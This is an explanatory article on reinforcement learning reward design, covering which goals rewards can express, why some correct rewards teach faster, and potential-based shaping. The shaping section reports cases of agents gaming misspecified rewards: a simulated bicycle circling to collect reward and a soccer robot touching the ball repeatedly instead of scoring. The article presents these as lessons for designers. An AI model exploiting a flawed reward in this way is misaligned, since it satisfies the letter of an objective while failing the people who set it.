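Skalse and Abate provide stronger evidence with modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "always be able to return to the start". In any one maze, a designer can work out which squares have no way back and penalise the agent for entering them. Skalse and Abate prove that a modal task has an equivalent ordinary reward in each individual environment, but that no one ordinary reward works in all environments, except when the task does not really depend on the environment. A designer who trains an agent on randomly generated mazes would therefore need a new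 list of penalties for each maze.

### Random tasks and a small grid

To test how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of a small environment and ran their linear program on each set. The environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, except when they were varying one of these. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no reward function that realised them. Tasks were realisable more often under the looser version, in which good policies need not tie, than under the strict one.

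The clearest trend was that tasks became harder to express as the good policies became less alike. The connectedness argument explains why. Four states and three actions give 81 policies, each with eight neighbours. If a designer picks two policies at random as the only good ones, the chance that they are neighbours is one in ten. If they aren't, no Markov reward can rank only those two above all the others. But real tasks are not random sets of policies, so these experiments can't show how often a designer would run into the problem. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

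In a second experiment, Q-learning agents learned on the grid with the fire, which comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. The agent slips sideways with probability 0.35. Some agents received the standard reward, which is 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Others received a reward designed by the linear program, with two very cautious policies as the acceptable set. Next to the fire, these policies move at right angles to the danger and rely on slipping to make progress. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes each, agents with the designed reward quickly learned one of the two cautious policies. Agents with the standard reward levelled off slightly short of a perfect match with either policy.

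This comparison is weak evidence about which reward makes agents learn faster. Agents were scored on their similarity to the cautious policies, but the standard reward makes a different policy optimal, so agents trained on it were partly learning another task. The researchers had also computed the designed reward from the policies they wanted, so it already contained the answer. Abel and colleagues' theory does not cover how rewards affect the learning process, which they leave to future work. A large margin ε between the values of good and bad policies does not guarantee quick learning.

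### The conditions behind the reward hypothesis

These results bear on the reward hypothesis, a claim by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, replied to the counterexamples by working out exactly which goals the claim covers. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, and prove that a Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

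- Completeness: for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: a preference between A and B stays the same if each is mixed with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor between 0 and 1.

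The first four are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and they guarantee that a number u(h), the utility of history h, can represent the preferences. The fifth axiom is new. It ensures that the utility of a step t followed by a history h breaks up into

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

which is the familiar discounted sum, except that the discount may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues have also published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

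Under the fifth axiom, an earlier step may shrink the difference between two continuations, even to zero, but may not reverse it. The "exactly one of two" task violates this axiom because the designer prefers action 2 in the second state after action 1 in the first, but prefers action 1 after action 2. The counterexample with the unreachable state fails instead because Bowling and colleagues assume that two policies that always produce the same histories are equally good.

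*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the hypothesis as settled on these terms, but argues that the goals of open-ended evolution are of a different kind. Under the theorem, a designer can determine whether a reward function can capture the intended goal by checking whether the goal satisfies the axioms. Many sensible goals violate an axiom, and the consequences depend on which one.

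### What memory adds

If a goal breaks only the fifth axiom, a reward with memory can represent it. Bowling and colleagues give the construction, in which the reward for a step is the change in utility that the step brings:

r(t after history h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

The rewards over an episode then add up to the utility of the whole history, whatever the preferences are. An agent can learn to move in a constant direction if the reward depends on its first move as well as its latest. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses a simpler task, in which an agent must visit a coffee machine and then an office. The agent's position alone doesn't determine whether arriving at the office should earn a reward, but adding one bit to record whether it has the coffee is enough.

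Memory also helps a reward function capture attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing. An ordinary agent prefers the gamble, which averages 5.5. A cautious designer might value a total at its square root, which makes the sure 5 worth 2.24 and the gamble worth 1.66 on average. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can produce this kind of transformation across all trajectories when the discount factor is at least 0.5. If the agent keeps track of its total so far, the reward can be the increase in the square root of that total.

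Goals with different time horizons need memory as well. In an example from Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, an agent can work or play at each step. Play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The total values of four plans are:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
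| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once, because from the second step on, work is worth 0.27 and play only 0.25. But an agent that forgets the past and plans afresh at each step treats every step as the first, so it plays forever and gets the worst result of the four. Pitis shows that the problem goes away if the state includes one extra number per objective that records how far its discounting has progressed.

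For this to work, the agent must have access to the same memory as the reward. An agent that can't tell whether it has the coffee can't choose sensibly between going to the coffee machine and going to the office. A reward machine supplies this memory by making its current state part of what the agent observes. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that standard learning algorithms then apply again. However, the added memory makes the learning problem larger. One bit for the coffee doubles the number of states, and remembering every action is impractical because four possible actions over ten steps already give more than a million sequences.

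### Goals that memory cannot express

Giving a reward function memory doesn't help when the goal concerns how often an agent succeeds across many episodes. Suppose a designer wants an agent to succeed at least half the time and doesn't care how far it exceeds that rate. Any reward that makes 60% success better than 40% also makes 90% better than 60%, because the expected reward keeps rising with the success rate. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) proves that no reward can express such a threshold, even if it can be any function of the entire trajectory.

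Limits on averages cause a similar problem. If a taxi must keep its average energy use below a limit, a plan that uses too much energy by itself can become acceptable, and even preferable, when mixed with trips that use little. Independence rules out such reversals. More generally, Skalse and Abate show that a single Markov reward can replace several rewards only if the designer is willing to add them up with fixed weights. It can't, for example, represent the goal of doing as well as possible on the worst-performing objective.

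Giving one goal absolute priority over another violates continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers a designer who regards any chance of a particular disaster, however small, as worse than any safe outcome. No finite penalty can express this preference. If an unsafe shortcut earns 10 extra points and adds a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, the penalty must exceed 10 million, and a smaller risk would need a larger penalty. In a single finite environment, a large enough penalty makes the right policy optimal, but how large it must be depends on the smallest difference in risk between policies, which the designer rarely knows.

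Shakerinava and colleagues show that a reward with two numbers solves the problem. The agent compares policies by safety first and uses the second number, the ordinary reward, only to break ties. This represents the preference exactly, but it may be awkward to use. A learner that estimates risks from experience will seldom find two policies exactly tied, so the ordinary reward would rarely affect its choice.

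### Other ways to state an objective

A reward with several numbers can also handle the "exactly one of two" task. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives the agent (0, 0) for action 1 and (1, −1) for action 2, and accepts a policy if its first return is at least 2 and its second is at least −8. With γ = 0.9, always taking action 2 gives returns of 10 and −10, which violates the second limit, and never taking it gives 0 and 0, which violates the first. The two good policies have returns of about (4.7, −4.7) and (5.3, −5.3), so both pass.

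Miura proves that the approach works for any set of deterministic policies, except when a good and a bad policy make identical visits. But it may need as many numbers as there are bad policies, and it gives the agent a list of limits to meet instead of a quantity to maximise. It also accepts an agent that tosses a coin at every step, whose returns of 5 and −5 meet both limits even though it doesn't follow the intended pattern. Adding more numbers can't exclude this agent, because its average visits are exactly halfway between those of the two good policies.

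Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating objectives, pair by pair, and found that none of the practical ones can express everything the others can. Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can, but under either kind of reward, a tiny change to a policy can change its value only slightly. Temporal logic does not have this limitation. For example, an agent that leaves a room for the goal with probability 0.001 on each step will almost surely get there eventually, so it gets a full score under the formula "eventually reach the goal", while an agent that never leaves gets zero. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, the first agent's value is only about 0.09. However, temporal logic cannot rank three deterministic policies as best, middle and worst in a deterministic environment, because a formula is either true or false of a trajectory.

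The most expressive options in the comparison, such as an arbitrary ordering of policies, are probably impractical to optimise in general. Abel and Ho (2026) observe in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that expressiveness has played little part in much of the history of rewards. Markov rewards became standard largely because they suit dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation of values that underlies Q-learning. In their comparison of goal languages, Abel and Ho list reward programs as more expressive than Markov rewards, but describe the programs' computational properties only as "diverse".

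## Why do two correct reward functions teach at different speeds?

A correct reward function determines which policy is best, but an agent has to find that policy using value estimates that start out wrong and improve slowly. Two reward functions with the same optimal policy can differ in how much more the best action is worth than the next best, and in how far ahead the agent must look to see that difference. The agent's starting estimates also affect how fast it learns, sometimes more than either of these factors.

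Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, measured how widely correct rewards vary. They used the Russell and Norvig grid with a goal and a fire, and fixed a target policy with one correct action in each square. They generated about 10 million reward functions by giving each square a random reward between −1 and 1. They kept the ones that made the target policy optimal, which were about 5,000, or 0.05%.

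Sowerby and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on these correct rewards for 10,000 steps. They counted the steps on which the highest-valued action in the agent's table matched the target policy's action. Total reward would have been misleading, because a reward function with larger numbers can give a higher total without better behaviour. The number of matching steps varied widely across the 5,000 rewards, although all of them would have led to the same policy with enough training.

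### The action gap and the subjective discount

The *action gap* in a state is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. If the best action is worth 5 and the next 4.99, an error of just over 0.01 in the agent's table of values can make it choose wrongly. If the next is worth 3, the agent can still choose correctly with a much less accurate table. Sowerby and colleagues use the smallest gap across all states.

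The size of the gap means little without a limit on the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles every gap, but a Q-learning agent whose table starts at zero makes the same choices, because all its estimates double too. Limiting rewards to between −1 and 1 makes comparisons between gaps fairer.

The second measure is based on the fact that algorithms such as Q-learning converge faster with a smaller discount factor. Sowerby and colleagues treat the discount factor γ as part of the environment, so the designer can't lower it but can choose a reward function that would still work if γ were lower. The *subjective discount* γ̃ of a reward function is the smallest value for which the target policy is optimal at every discount factor from γ̃ up to and including γ. If γ̃ is 0.5, the target policy would be optimal even for an agent that values a reward ten steps away at about a thousandth of an immediate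 one. The agent being trained still uses γ.

Among the 5,000 random rewards, a low subjective discount predicted fast learning well but not perfectly. This is a correlation, and rewards with a low subjective discount may have other properties that help the agent learn fast.

### Designing a faster reward

Sowerby and colleagues also searched for fast rewards directly, with a linear program much like that of Abel and colleagues. The designer supplies a model of the environment, a target policy and a trial value for γ̃. The program finds the rewards that make δ as large as possible under three conditions:

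- With discount γ, the target action in every state is worth at least δ more than any other action.
- The same holds with discount γ̃.
- Every reward lies between −1 and 1.

The value of an action assumes that the agent takes it once and follows the target policy from then on. If δ is above zero, the target policy is optimal at both discount factors. The program doesn't check the factors in between, although the definition of the subjective discount covers them too. A designer can find the lowest γ̃ that works by repeating the calculation with different values. Sowerby and colleagues added the condition δ ≥ 0.01 because the search for a low subjective discount could otherwise shrink the action gap to zero.

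On the grid, the lowest subjective discount among the random rewards was around 0.55, and the linear program brought it down to nearly zero. Sowerby and colleagues compared one of its rewards with the textbook's:

| Reward | Each step | Goal | Fire | Correct actions in 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | −0.04 | 1 | −1 | 83,666 |
| Linear program | −0.0223 | 0.6119 | −1 | 88,364 |

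On average over 100 runs, the new reward cut the number of wrong actions by about 29%, from 16,334 to 11,636. This is a modest gain over a reward that already worked well. Scaled so that the goal is worth 1, the new reward's values are about −0.036, 1 and −1.63, so the main change is a heavier penalty for the fire.

Agents learned fastest at an intermediate subjective discount, rather than the lowest possible one. Sowerby and colleagues suspect that a moderate discount acts as a kind of regularisation, keeping the learner from fitting its early, noisy experience too closely.

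### Goal rewards and step penalties on a chain

A simpler environment lets us calculate the gaps by hand. It has 60 states in a row, with the agent at the left end and the goal at the right. The agent can move one state left or right. The discount factor γ is 0.95. Rewards belong to states, so a reward d steps ahead is multiplied by γ^d.

The gap is smallest in the leftmost state, 59 steps from the goal. Moving right there begins the shortest route, while moving left leaves the agent in place and wastes a step. If the goal pays 1 and all other states pay nothing, the two actions are worth γ^59 and γ^60. The gap is

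γ^59 − γ^60 = γ^59 (1 − γ) ≈ 0.0024

Now suppose the agent instead loses 1 on every step until it reaches the goal. If it always moves right, its total discounted loss is 1 + γ + … + γ^58. Wasting a step first adds γ^59 ≈ 0.0485 to that loss, so this is the gap. If a reward function combines the goal reward with the step penalty, its gap is the sum of the two gaps.

| Reward | Smallest action gap | Subjective discount |
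|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | γ^59 (1 − γ) ≈ 0.0024 | none |
| −1 per step | γ^59 ≈ 0.0485 | 0.9249 |
| Both | γ^59 (2 − γ) ≈ 0.0509 | 0.9238 |

The subjective discounts in the table depend on the requirement that the gap be at least 0.01, so the two measures are hardly independent on the chain. Moving right is optimal there at any positive discount factor, so without that requirement all three rewards would have a subjective discount near zero. The value 0.9249 is the discount factor at which γ^59 equals 0.01. The goal reward has no subjective discount because its gap stays below 0.01 at every discount factor.

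Agents learned much faster with the step penalty or the combined reward than with the goal reward, as the gaps would suggest. But the gap can't explain the difference between the goal reward and the step penalty. A state d steps from the goal is worth γ^d under the goal reward and

−(1 − γ^d) / (1 − γ) = 20 (γ^d − 1)

under the step penalty. The second set of values is the first set lowered by 1 and multiplied by 20. Q-learning's updates preserve this relation. An agent with the step penalty and a table of zeros therefore makes the same choices as an agent with the goal reward and a table of ones, as long as ties and random exploration fall the same way. The goal reward's action gap is 0.0024 whether the table starts with zeros or ones. Only the starting values differ, so they must account for the difference in speed.

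### Why starting values matter

Earlier theoretical work suggested that Q-learning without an added exploration method could take exponential time to reach a goal, yet experimenters were reporting good results. In *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Koenig and Simmons (1993) traced this conflict to the form of the reward and the initial Q-values, which had seemed like minor details.

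If an agent's value table starts at zero and only reaching the goal gives a reward, an agent that always takes the highest-valued action and breaks ties at random will wander at random until its first success. Until then, it behaves just as it would with the all-zero DoorKey reward. The table doesn't even record which actions the agent has tried, and replaying old experience doesn't help because it contains no reward.

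With a penalty of 1 per step, the value of the first action the agent tries in a state drops to −1, while the untried actions stay at 0. The next time the agent visits the state, it prefers an untried action. The zeros are *optimistic*, meaning at least as high as the true values, so they push the agent to explore. *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) proves that a goal reward works in the same way if all the values start at 1. Trying an action for the first time then lowers its value to γ, and the untried actions again look better.

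On the 60-state chain, an agent that moves at random takes 59 × 60 = 3,540 steps on average to first reach the goal. Random exploration takes far longer in environments that undo progress. Suppose there are 20 states in a line, and in each state one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. A random agent needs 19 correct choices in a row, which takes 2^20 − 2 steps on average, or more than a million. With step penalties, the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, a product of 2 × 20² = 800 here.

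If the number of actions can grow with the number of states n, the worst case is proportional to n³. Koenig and Simmons's *Exploration with and without a Map* also shows that no algorithm without prior knowledge of the environment can improve on this growth rate across all environments. Some algorithms still do much better in particular environments, so a better reward does not fully make up for the limits of a simple learner. In one family of environments with 61 states, Q-learning can need at least 13,485 steps to reach the goal, while a version that builds a map never needs more than 1,484.

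These proofs cover deterministic environments, and they count steps only until the agent first reaches the goal. Koenig left the analysis of Q-learning in random environments to future work. In a random environment, a run of bad luck can push the estimated value of a good action below its true value. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action may then never try that action again, which is one reason agents also need some random exploration.

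The DoorKey sketch has no hole for an ordinary step, so no choice of its five numbers can add a step penalty. Such a penalty may be the simplest way to speed up a learner whose values start at zero. A designer would have to extend the sketch or change those starting values.

### Equal and rising rewards for subgoals

Sowerby and colleagues also used the chain to test rewards for intermediate progress. They placed 19 subgoals, one on every third state. The reward was 1 at the goal, −0.7 at each subgoal and −1 at every other state, so reaching a subgoal was slightly better than an ordinary step. Agents learned more slowly with this reward than with the combined reward, which had no subgoals.

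The action gap helps explain the difference in speed. For an agent that has just passed the first subgoal, on the third state, going on to the goal is worth about −17.033, and turning back to visit the subgoal again first is worth about −17.037. This gap of 0.004 is less than a tenth of the smallest gap under the combined reward. If the subgoal reward were −0.6 instead of −0.7, turning back would be the better choice and the reward function would no longer be correct, because moving back and forth between a subgoal and its neighbour would be worth more than reaching a distant goal.

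The linear program produced subgoal rewards that rise as the agent approaches the goal, which counteracts discounting. The subjective discount fell from 0.9510 to 0.8232, and agents learned much faster than with equal subgoal rewards.

When the linear program could set a separate reward for every state, it lowered the subjective discount to 0.2128. The resulting rewards zigzag upwards, which allows large increases from state to state within the range of −1 to 1. All are negative before the goal, so the agent gains nothing by lingering. Sowerby and colleagues also tested another correct reward with a separate value for every state but an action gap close to zero, and agents did much worse with it. These results are better evidence for the action gap than the comparison between goal rewards and step penalties, because a change in starting values can't turn one of these rewards into another.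 But this evidence comes from a few hand-picked rewards on one chain.

### Tiered rewards without a known policy

The linear program needs a target policy and a complete model of the environment, which a designer seldom has. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, looked for a rule that requires less. (This is Zhiyuan Zhou, Sowerby's co-author, and not the Zhou of Zhou and Li.) The designer sorts the states into tiers from worst to best and gives each tier a reward, such that

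r₁ < r₂ / (1 − γ) < r₃ / (1 − γ)² < … ≤ 0

With γ = 0.9, each tier below the top must carry a penalty more than ten times that of the tier above it, so that the agent prefers moving up at once to staying where it is. Zhou and colleagues prove that, whatever the environment's probabilities, no other policy both reaches the good states sooner and avoids the bad ones for longer than the resulting policy.

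A simple ordering of the rewards gives no such guarantee. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random reward functions for the Russell and Norvig grid in which the fire gave less reward than an ordinary square, and an ordinary square less than the goal. For 90.5% of them, the policy that maximised the reward was worse by this standard than some other policy. In one example, the fire gives −1, an ordinary square −0.9 and the goal 0. With γ = 0.9, wandering forever gives a discounted total of −9 and entering the fire gives only −1, so an agent some way from the goal may get the most reward by walking into the fire.

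The rule also sped up learning. In a grid where the agent had to collect four flags in order, Q-learning agents learned faster with tiered rewards than with a plain step penalty. A third reward, which added the tiers to the step penalty as shaping rewards, was far slower than both when the Q-table started at zero. The shaping rewards were positive when the agent stayed within a tier, so zero was no longer an optimistic starting value. Starting the table at very high values removed most of this slowdown, but the tiered reward was still the fastest.

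Zhou and colleagues then trained neural networks with PPO on images of three MiniGrid tasks, including DoorKey and FourRooms, and scored the agents on the default reward. Tiered rewards again gave the fastest learning overall, although FourRooms results varied a great deal between runs. More tiers helped in DoorKey, where seven or nine were much better than three or five, but performance in FourRooms fell with more than five. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to rescaling rewards to between −1 and 0 to keep training stable, which put the upper tiers so close to zero that the network could barely distinguish them.

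### Reward scale and action gaps in neural networks

The scale of the rewards affects how a neural network learns, though it makes no difference to a table that starts at zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why for policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly. Each update depends on the advantage, the amount by which an action did better than expected. Very large advantages can make updates too large, and tiny ones can stall learning. The usual remedy is to subtract the average advantage in a batch from each advantage and divide by the standard deviation.

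*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that, if returns are normalised in this way, multiplying every reward by the same positive number or adding the same constant to every reward does not affect standard policy-gradient learning. The result for addition holds only if the constant shifts all returns equally. A step penalty does not do this when an episode ends at the goal, because slow episodes then lose more than quick ones. Normalisation therefore removes the effect of scale but leaves the difference between a goal reward and a step penalty.

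The choice of normalisation can decide whether training works. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) describes a language model trained to write reusable problem-solving programs. The reward was normalised by a maximum score, part of which was estimated with a formula. Changing only that formula lowered the average pass rate from 97.8% to 70.4%. Of the three runs with the new formula, two ended below 58% and one reached 98.5%. With so few runs, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the variation between them suggests that a reward should not be judged from a single run.

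The evidence on action gaps is more mixed. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) tested why low discount factors work badly. They concluded that the main problem is the difference in gap size between states, rather than small gaps, as is commonly believed. In the chain, under the goal reward, the gap is 0.0024 in the leftmost state and 0.093 next to the goal, about 38 times as large. The step penalty makes both gaps 20 times larger, so the ratio stays the same. Van Seijen and colleagues made the gaps more even by having the agent learn the logarithms of values, which allowed approximate learners to work with lower discount factors.

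Robotics research gives more direct support for the idea that small differences in value are hard to learn. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines agents that learn small corrections to an existing controller. The network's value estimates tend not to reflect the effect of these corrections because they are so small. In a simulated peg-insertion task, normalisation inside the network roughly doubled its sensitivity to the corrections and sped up learning, with no change to the reward.

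Values far from zero cause a different difficulty. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues point out in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) that networks usually start with estimates near zero and need many small updates to reach such values. On the chain, the leftmost state is worth about 0.05 under the goal reward and −19 under the step penalty. The penalty encourages exploration, but it also means the network's estimates have to change much more.

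Nagarajan and colleagues shorten the distance by adding a layer that lets the actions in a state share most of their value. If the network outputs 3 and 1 for two actions, the layer might add twice their average to each, giving 7 and 5. The difference between the actions is still 2, but the network has to produce only the smaller numbers. Across 57 Atari games, the layer improved overall scores and widened the action gaps. It also greatly reduced overestimation of values, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the wider gaps.

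### Faster learning and better final behaviour

The reward that helps an agent learn fastest at first may not produce the best final performance. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares a constant penalty of 1 per step with dense rewards that guide a robot arm towards its target. The penalty arrives on every step, but the paper groups it with sparse rewards because it contains no information about which way to go. In tests on simulated and industrial arms, agents learned faster with the guiding rewards. However, agents trained with the step penalty eventually performed better, even when the researchers scored them on the guiding rewards, so which reward looks better depends on how long the experiment runs.

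A similar trade-off appears in language models, which are often trained with a reward model, a network that scores answers in place of human judges. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a reward model's accuracy, which is how often it ranks two answers correctly, from its *reward variance*. The variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers the language model gives to the same prompt. Like the action gap, it measures how clearly a reward separates good choices from bad ones, but it gives most weight to the choices the learner currently makes.

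Razin and colleagues prove that training slows as the variance of the reward falls, however accurate the reward is. The minimum training time grows in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum ten times longer. Low variance also helps explain why agents learn slowly from sparse rewards. If an untrained agent succeeds in one attempt out of 1,000, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the variance is about 0.001.

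In their main experiment, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several rewards, all normalised to the same scale. The "true" score came from another reward model that stood in for human judgement. One reward ranked every pair of answers correctly but had a variance of only 0.111. Another ranked the language model's own answers correctly only 66% of the time but had a variance of 0.630. The language model improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward even worked better than training on the true score, which had a variance of 0.256. With longer training, the true score levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and could start to fall.

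Variance also depends on the learner. A reward that clearly separates one language model's answers may give nearly equal scores to everything another is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that which of two rewards is better can depend on the starting model, and they also found this in experiments with several Pythia and Llama models. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) changes the reward as the learner improves. In one construction, the first reward penalises only the worst action. Once the agent has stopped choosing that action, the next reward penalises the second-worst action too. A sketch with one fixed number in each hole cannot express a reward that changes in this way.

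## Can hints be added without changing what is learned?

Hints can be added without changing what the agent learns if they take one particular mathematical form. If a reward is correct but the agent learns slowly from it, a designer can use reward shaping, which keeps the original reward and adds smaller ones for intermediate progress. Many natural ways of doing this change the task, as happened in two well-known failures.

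### The circling bicycle and the vibrating soccer player

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, according to their account quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because part of every lap led towards the goal and so earned a reward.

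Klassen's slides illustrate the problem with four positions in a row and a goal at the end. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every forward move, a step forward and back gives a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1. The agent can always gain another point by making one more round trip before reaching the goal.

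In the second failure, which Parr (2024) describes in *Shaping*, a robot soccer player receives a reward for getting the ball as well as for scoring. It "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score.

Andre and Teller, in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, used similar hints safely when they evolved programs for a simulated soccer tournament in 1998. Over a whole game, getting near the ball could change a player's score by at most a thousandth of a point, kicking it by a hundredth, and keeping it in the opponents' half by a tenth, while each goal counted for a full point. Each item outweighed all the lesser ones combined, so the hints had almost no effect once a team could score. This worked because each hint's total effect per game was capped. If a rule only required one goal to be worth more than one touch, like the DoorKey constraint on the goal reward, an agent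 could still collect more reward from repeated touches than from a goal.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that needs no such limits. The designer chooses a *potential function* Φ, which assigns a number to every state, such as minus the distance to the goal. For moving from state s to state s′, the agent receives the original reward plus

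F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The shaping reward F is positive when the agent moves to a state with sufficiently higher potential and negative when it moves back. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any potential function.

The proof adds up the discounted shaping rewards along a trajectory s0, s1, s2 and so on:

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + …

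The first bracket contains +γΦ(s1) and the second contributes −γΦ(s1). The next pair cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. After N steps only the two ends remain:

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s0)

If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero, which leaves

shaped return = original return − Φ(s0)

The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, including the imperfect ones that training usually produces.

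A two-state example shows why an agent gains nothing by going in loops. Let state A have potential 0 and state B have potential 10, with γ = 0.9. Moving from A to B adds a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Moving back adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is discounted to −9 because it comes one step later, so the loop adds zero in total.

An agent that starts in B gets a total of −10 whether it loops forever or stays put. If it stays, each step earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and these losses add up to 10 after discounting. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares potential-based shaping with *direct* shaping, which gives the agent the current value of Φ itself. With direct shaping, an agent that stayed in B would collect 10 on every step.

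The DoorKey constraint on picking up and dropping the key approximates this rule. Suppose the potential is Φ when the agent holds the key and 0 when it doesn't. The agent then receives a reward of γΦ for picking up the key and a penalty of Φ for dropping it. If the pick-up reward is 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.505, slightly more than the 0.5 that the constraint requires. The larger penalty removes the small net reward the agent could otherwise gain by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key.

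Potential-based shaping also subtracts about 0.005 from the agent's reward for every step on which it holds the key, which the DoorKey sketch can't do. An agent that picks up the key and then stands still forever therefore keeps its 0.5 under the sketch, but under potential-based shaping the deductions gradually cancel that reward and the agent ends with zero, the same as an agent that never moved.

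### The sense in which the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any shaping rule not derived from a potential changes the optimal policy in some environment. Such a rule may therefore lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer makes further assumptions about the environment.

Other rules can still be harmless in some environments. For example, a bonus does no harm if it is too small to outweigh any action gap, but some other environment will have smaller gaps. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Using the additional changes generally requires knowing how the environment responds to actions, so the potential-based form is valuable to designers who don't know this.

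Small departures from the form can matter. Parr notes that people sometimes leave out the discount factor and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In the two-state example, moving to B then gives a reward of 10. Moving back one step later gives −10, which is worth −9 after discounting, so each loop adds a net reward of 1.

### Episodes that end

The proof needs the leftover term γ^N Φ(s_N) to vanish, which need not happen if an episode stops after N steps. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two goals, both one step away from a state with potential 0:

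| Goal | Original reward | Potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000γ |
| g2 | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ |

The agent should choose g2, but the shaped reward favours g1 whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final step. That only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the two goals can also have different potentials.

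The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. The reward at the last step is then the original reward minus Φ(s), which removes all the potential the agent has built up. This also applies to time limits. If training stops an episode after 250 steps, the state where it stops must be given zero potential at that step, although it can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it in another episode.

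### Shaping and initial values

The theorem of Ng and colleagues guarantees nothing about how fast an agent learns. It also rules out larger gaps between action values as an explanation for faster learning, because shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s).

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) showed what shaping changes for a tabular Q-learning agent by comparing two agents. The first receives shaping rewards and starts with Q0(s, a). The second receives no shaping and starts with Q0(s, a) + Φ(s).

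Suppose the two have had the same experience and have so far changed their entries by the same amounts, ΔQ. On the next step, the error that the second agent corrects is

r + γ max_b [Q0(s′, b) + Φ(s′) + ΔQ(s′, b)] − [Q0(s, a) + Φ(s) + ΔQ(s, a)]

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action b, it can come out of the maximum as γΦ(s′). Adding −Φ(s) gives the shaping reward that the first agent receives. Both agents therefore make the same correction, and their tables always differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect rules that only compare actions, such as taking the best action with occasional random ones. Wiewiora concluded that a designer with a table should simply put the potential into the initial values.

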